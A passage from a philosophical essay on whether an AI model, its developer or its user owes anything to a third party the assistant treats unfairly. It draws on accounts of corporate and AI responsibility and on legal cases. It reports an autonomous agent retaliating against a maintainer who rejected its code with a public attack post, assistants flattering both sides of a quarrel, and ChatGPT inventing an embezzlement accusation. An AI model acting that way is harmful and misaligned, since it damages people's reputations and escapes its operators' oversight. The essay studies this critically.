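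His reason is that a well-organised company is an agent in its own right, with something like beliefs and goals that it acts on. Economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, and he thinks this is provisional grounds for believing that they really are. An AI system can be an agent in the same sense. He even suggests regarding companies as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

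List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to its own judgements, have the information it needs to make them (or reasonable access to it), and control its choice. He doesn't argue that something must be responsible merely because we would like somebody to be. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, even if no human is to blame either. He thinks that some companies meet the three conditions and that future AI systems could, but he doesn't claim that existing systems do.

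A critic can reply that companies respond to moral reasons only because the people in them do. If Tom writes to a ferry company, someone reads his letter and sees the point of it. List answers that what matters is whether an entity as a whole can respond to reasons, and that different mechanisms could make this possible. He seems right that nothing rules this out. But every company that has answered a complaint had people in it, so the comparison shows only that a duty-bearer needn't be a single human being, not that an agent with no people in it can bear duties.

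### Could the assistant answer Tom?

A company may understand the difference between right and wrong and still be unable to treat anyone as having a say. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, build an account of corporate responsibility on Darwall's idea that a demand assumes a listener who can recognise it. They set three conditions, and claim neither that any company meets them nor that the account covers AI:

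- **Attitude.** Other people must be able to form reactive attitudes such as resentment towards the company.
- **Address.** Someone who expresses such an attitude to the company must be able to start a dialogue with it.
- **Authority.** The company must be able to give weight to people's complaints because those people made them, look at its own conduct from their side, and respond properly. A proper response may mean explaining itself, or else admitting fault, making amends and committing itself to change.

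Their example of a company that fails the authority condition is an imaginary charity that runs excellent schools. The charity discovers that a staff member has abused pupils, weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, and covers up the abuse. It can reason and revise its goals, but it considers the children only as a threat to its mission.

An assistant might fail in a similar way. Suppose Tom opens the same assistant on his own phone and complains about the message. It may well apologise. But it would normally have no access to Dana's conversation, so it would be relying on Tom's word, and might apologise just as readily to someone who had made up the complaint. (In the tests led by Cheng, assistants often sided with both narrators of the same quarrel.) Since anybody could get the apology by asking, it doesn't show that the assistant recognises Tom's authority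 to ask for one.

The assistant can't commit itself to much either, because a promise to Tom doesn't change the model that will talk to the next angry sister. The developer can retrain that model or change its instructions, but the assistant can't.

Some philosophers think emotion is the main obstacle. David Shoemaker argues that angry blame asks the wrongdoer to feel remorse, which he regards as inseparable from pain. Morrison and colleagues reply that we can't observe another human's sincerity directly, so a believable sign of it must be enough. For a company, a change of policy could be such a sign. An assistant gives up nothing by saying it is sorry, so its words are weaker evidence of remorse.

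| What the duty-bearer needs | Who requires it | Does a present assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Something like beliefs and goals, and action based on them | List | Probably, in a thin sense |
| The information to judge its choice, or access to it | List | Yes in Dana's case, since it can ask her questions |
| Control over its choice | List | In dispute, since its developer shapes its behaviour and insistent users can make it give way |
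| Judgements of right and wrong that guide what it does | List | In dispute, since it writes such judgements but may not make them |
| Giving weight to Tom's complaint because it is his | Morrison and colleagues | In dispute |
| Making amends and committing itself to change | Morrison and colleagues | Hardly at all without its developer |
| Caring about getting it right | Critics of the rulebook machine | In dispute, with little evidence either way |

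Control may be less of a problem than it seems. List points out that parents do much to shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Volunteers also give way to insistent callers, and we regard that as weakness rather than a lack of control.

The last two rows of the table are more serious. Amends and commitments depend partly on how companies set up their products. For example, a developer could give an assistant a way to check Tom's complaint against the record and to change how it treats later users. But nobody knows what change to a product would make an assistant care, or how to tell if it did. So it is doubtful that a current assistant can owe Tom anything, though nobody has shown that it can't.

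### Blaming the assistant anyway

Tom may have reason to blame the assistant even if it can't owe him anything. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame does for us and which of its uses would remain if we blamed a machine. They require the machine to have only the thin sort of agency that List describes.

The paper concludes that blame can't give the assistant what it deserves, because it is doubtful that blame can hurt it. The paper also doubts that anyone's suffering is good in itself. But blame can serve other purposes. Tom can protest that nobody should talk about him like that, and a protest can make sense even if its target will never understand it, as with protests against slaveholders who died long ago. A cousin who calls the reply unfair shows Tom that she is on his side. Dana can stop asking the assistant about her family, much as an employer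 stops giving important work to someone careless. Blame might also change the assistant's behaviour if engineers built it to learn from complaints.

A paper accepted in April 2023 doubted that people could have a proper moral conversation with models like ChatGPT, which couldn't explain or justify their decisions. Current assistants offer a justification for almost anything, but it is hard to tell whether that justification had any part in producing the reply.

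Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They leave open whether such systems are ever blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is normally unfair because it hurts that person, and Altehenger and Menges think this objection doesn't apply if the target can't be hurt.

Their argument gives Tom a use for his anger, but it doesn't show that he has a claim against the assistant. The uses of blame that hold up best mainly concern the person who blames and those who hear it. If Tom can protest against something whether or not it owed him anything, his protest isn't evidence that it owed him something.

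Anger at the product may also draw attention away from the company. Altehenger and Menges accept this, and say that we should sometimes blame only the designer or the company. But they think an immediate response to the machine may occasionally be worth the risk, for instance to support a victim on the spot. That reason applies more to a robot that insults a customer in a café than to a chat that Tom discovers months later, when he has time to write to the company.

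### Tom's claim against the people involved

List says that people can answer for an AI system's actions if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Here, Dana operates the assistant, the organisation that offers it to her authorised its use, and the developer designed it. The provider and the developer may be the same company, as when she uses ChatGPT, or separate organisations, as when an advice charity replaces its volunteers with an assistant built on another company's model.

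Dana can wrong Tom in particular. She knows him, puts his name in the message and decides whether to send it. Using an assistant doesn't reduce the care she owes him. She may say that the assistant encouraged her, which could make her less blameworthy, but she could still have asked her mother about the money.

She isn't responsible for everything that went wrong, though. In the version where she asks whether Tom exploits their mother and never acts on the answer, she has only asked for advice, which she is entitled to do, and she isn't responsible for the answer being unfair.

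The developer, though, has never heard of Tom, so when it trained the assistant it can only have owed him what it owed to anyone users might discuss. A duty this general can still be owed to particular people, as with the driver at the blind bend. An English case, *Stennett v Hancock and Peters* (1939), is closer to the developer's position. Part of a lorry's wheel came off, ran onto the pavement and injured a pedestrian. The judge held that the man who had carelessly repaired the wheel was liable to her, although he knew nothing about her when he did the work. The lorry's owner wasn't liable, because he had reasonably trusted the repairer.

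The developer's duty to make its assistant fair is owed to everybody, but it seems to be owed partly to Tom, because only he can drop a complaint that the developer's carelessness gives him. One might object that the duty isn't really his because he can't waive it. He could release the volunteer by saying "write what you like about me", but he can't release the developer, because the same training protects everyone else. A restaurant customer who doesn't mind dirt can't release the kitchen from cleaning either, but if the food makes him ill, only he can drop his complaint.

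His claim against the developer is different, however. The volunteer owes him a fair reply, while the developer owes him reasonable care in building an assistant that will write millions of replies. Tests by Pulipaka and colleagues showed that better instructions can make an assistant much fairer without making it colder. A company that knew this and kept the ordinary instructions would be exposing people like Tom to a risk it could easily reduce, and those treated unfairly could say it had wronged them. If the company switched to the better instructions, Tom might still get an equally unfair reply, but the company might have done everything it owed him.

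Tom could object that this lets the company off too easily, because the company itself called him an exploiter. If a bank's computer sends you a letter saying you have defaulted on a loan, you say the bank accused you, even though no employee wrote the letter or has heard of you. On this view, the company speaks through its assistant and so owes Tom a fair reply. List reports a related suggestion from a reviewer of his paper. Private law judges conduct by an objective standard, so an AI system might fall below that standard, and make the company that uses it liable, without being a moral agent.

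The comparison with the bank fits some replies better than others. A bank decides what its letters say, but the maker of a word processor isn't responsible for what Dana types into it. An assistant that only tidies up her words is like the word processor. But when it assures her that Tom is exploiting their mother, or adds that he has a history of manipulating people, the accusation comes from the company's product, and Tom has good reason to treat it as the company's own.

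### When nobody has broken a duty

Suppose that the company isn't speaking through its assistant in this way. The developer took reasonable care and Dana only asked for advice, but the assistant still called Tom an exploiter. On a definition List takes from Johannes Himmelreich, there is a responsibility gap when something that can act, but isn't fit to be held responsible, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, and a person who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. The unfair reply fits this definition if a volunteer would have wronged Tom by giving it. In that case, Tom could have claimed something from the volunteer that he can't claim from anyone here.

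Money can fill some of the gap. List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for the harm an AI system does even if nobody was at fault, with insurance to cover the cost. He also proposes that society allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what they do. A company could also accept responsibility voluntarily in advance. But Tom hasn't lost any money, and he would probably rather have a correction and an apology. A company that did nothing wrong can still correct a false statement, but it can only express regret about what happened.

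Suppose, for illustration, that assistants treated the absent person unfairly in one conversation in ten, and volunteers did so in three in ten. People like Tom would be better off if their relatives consulted the assistant, although nobody might be answerable when it treated them unfairly. It would be perverse to prefer the volunteers just so that more victims had someone to resent. But we rarely have to choose between fairer treatment and accountability, because making a company answer for its assistant's mistakes doesn't require making the assistant worse.

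### What Tom could do about it

In 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib. According to *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece in Undark by the bioethicist Adam Schiavi, Shambaugh had rejected code that the agent submitted. The agent then researched him and wrote the post, which portrayed the rejection as prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own, with little oversight.

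Shambaugh wasn't absent in the way Tom was, since he had dealt with the agent and could read what it wrote. He could defend himself in public, as Tom could have done if he had known. But Shambaugh had no named person to hold responsible for the post. Schiavi warns that treating agents as persons would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the machine for what they started. He wants every agent that acts in public to have a named human owner who sets limits on what it may do, can stop it, and remains answerable even if it exceeds those limits. For Dana's message, that owner would presumably be Dana. Schiavi's proposal would help people in Shambaugh's position more than it would help Tom, whose family already knows who sent the message.

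People can also sue over a chatbot's false statements about them. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the accusation and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The judge also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor damage that he could recover for. The trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how a company's general precautions can count against a particular person's complaint.

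Tom would have a harder case against the assistant's makers than against his sister Dana, because the accusation started with her and the family heard it from her. In England he would also have to show that the statement had caused serious harm to his reputation, or was likely to, and a draft that Dana deleted would be very unlikely to meet that test.

Tom has to find out before he can complain to anybody. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers, for information about controls and remedies. Thirty of the documents clearly showed effects on third parties. Two clearly showed a way to undo or repair an action, and only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge one. That document was about designing contestable AI in general and didn't describe a working agent. Another 28 gave partial information about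 how to challenge an action.

These figures don't show how often outsiders get notice or a chance to object. Companies may have unpublished procedures, many of the research papers were about something else, and one person did the coding. The study does suggest that people who write about agents notice the effects on outsiders much more often than they explain what an outsider can do.

Morrison and colleagues think a company is a moral agent only if everyone can address it, directly or through a representative, and it has a procedure for considering what they say. A company that listened only at shareholder meetings would fail this test, and so would one that paid somebody to read its social media messages but never passed them on to decision-makers. An AI company that learned about unfair replies only from its users' ratings would have the same fault, since Tom isn't a user. He could use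 the company's complaints address, the press or the courts, but only once he knew there was something to complain about.

Telling Tom automatically would be worse, because people with violent partners couldn't safely ask an assistant for help if it notified everyone they discussed. The company can't simply search Dana's conversations on his behalf either, because she spoke in confidence. Notifying people makes more sense once an assistant does something to Tom or his relatives directly, for example by sending his family the accusation from Dana's phone. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what the agent did that involved them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the matter corrected. A short note under the message could give the family this information without revealing anything else Dana had said.
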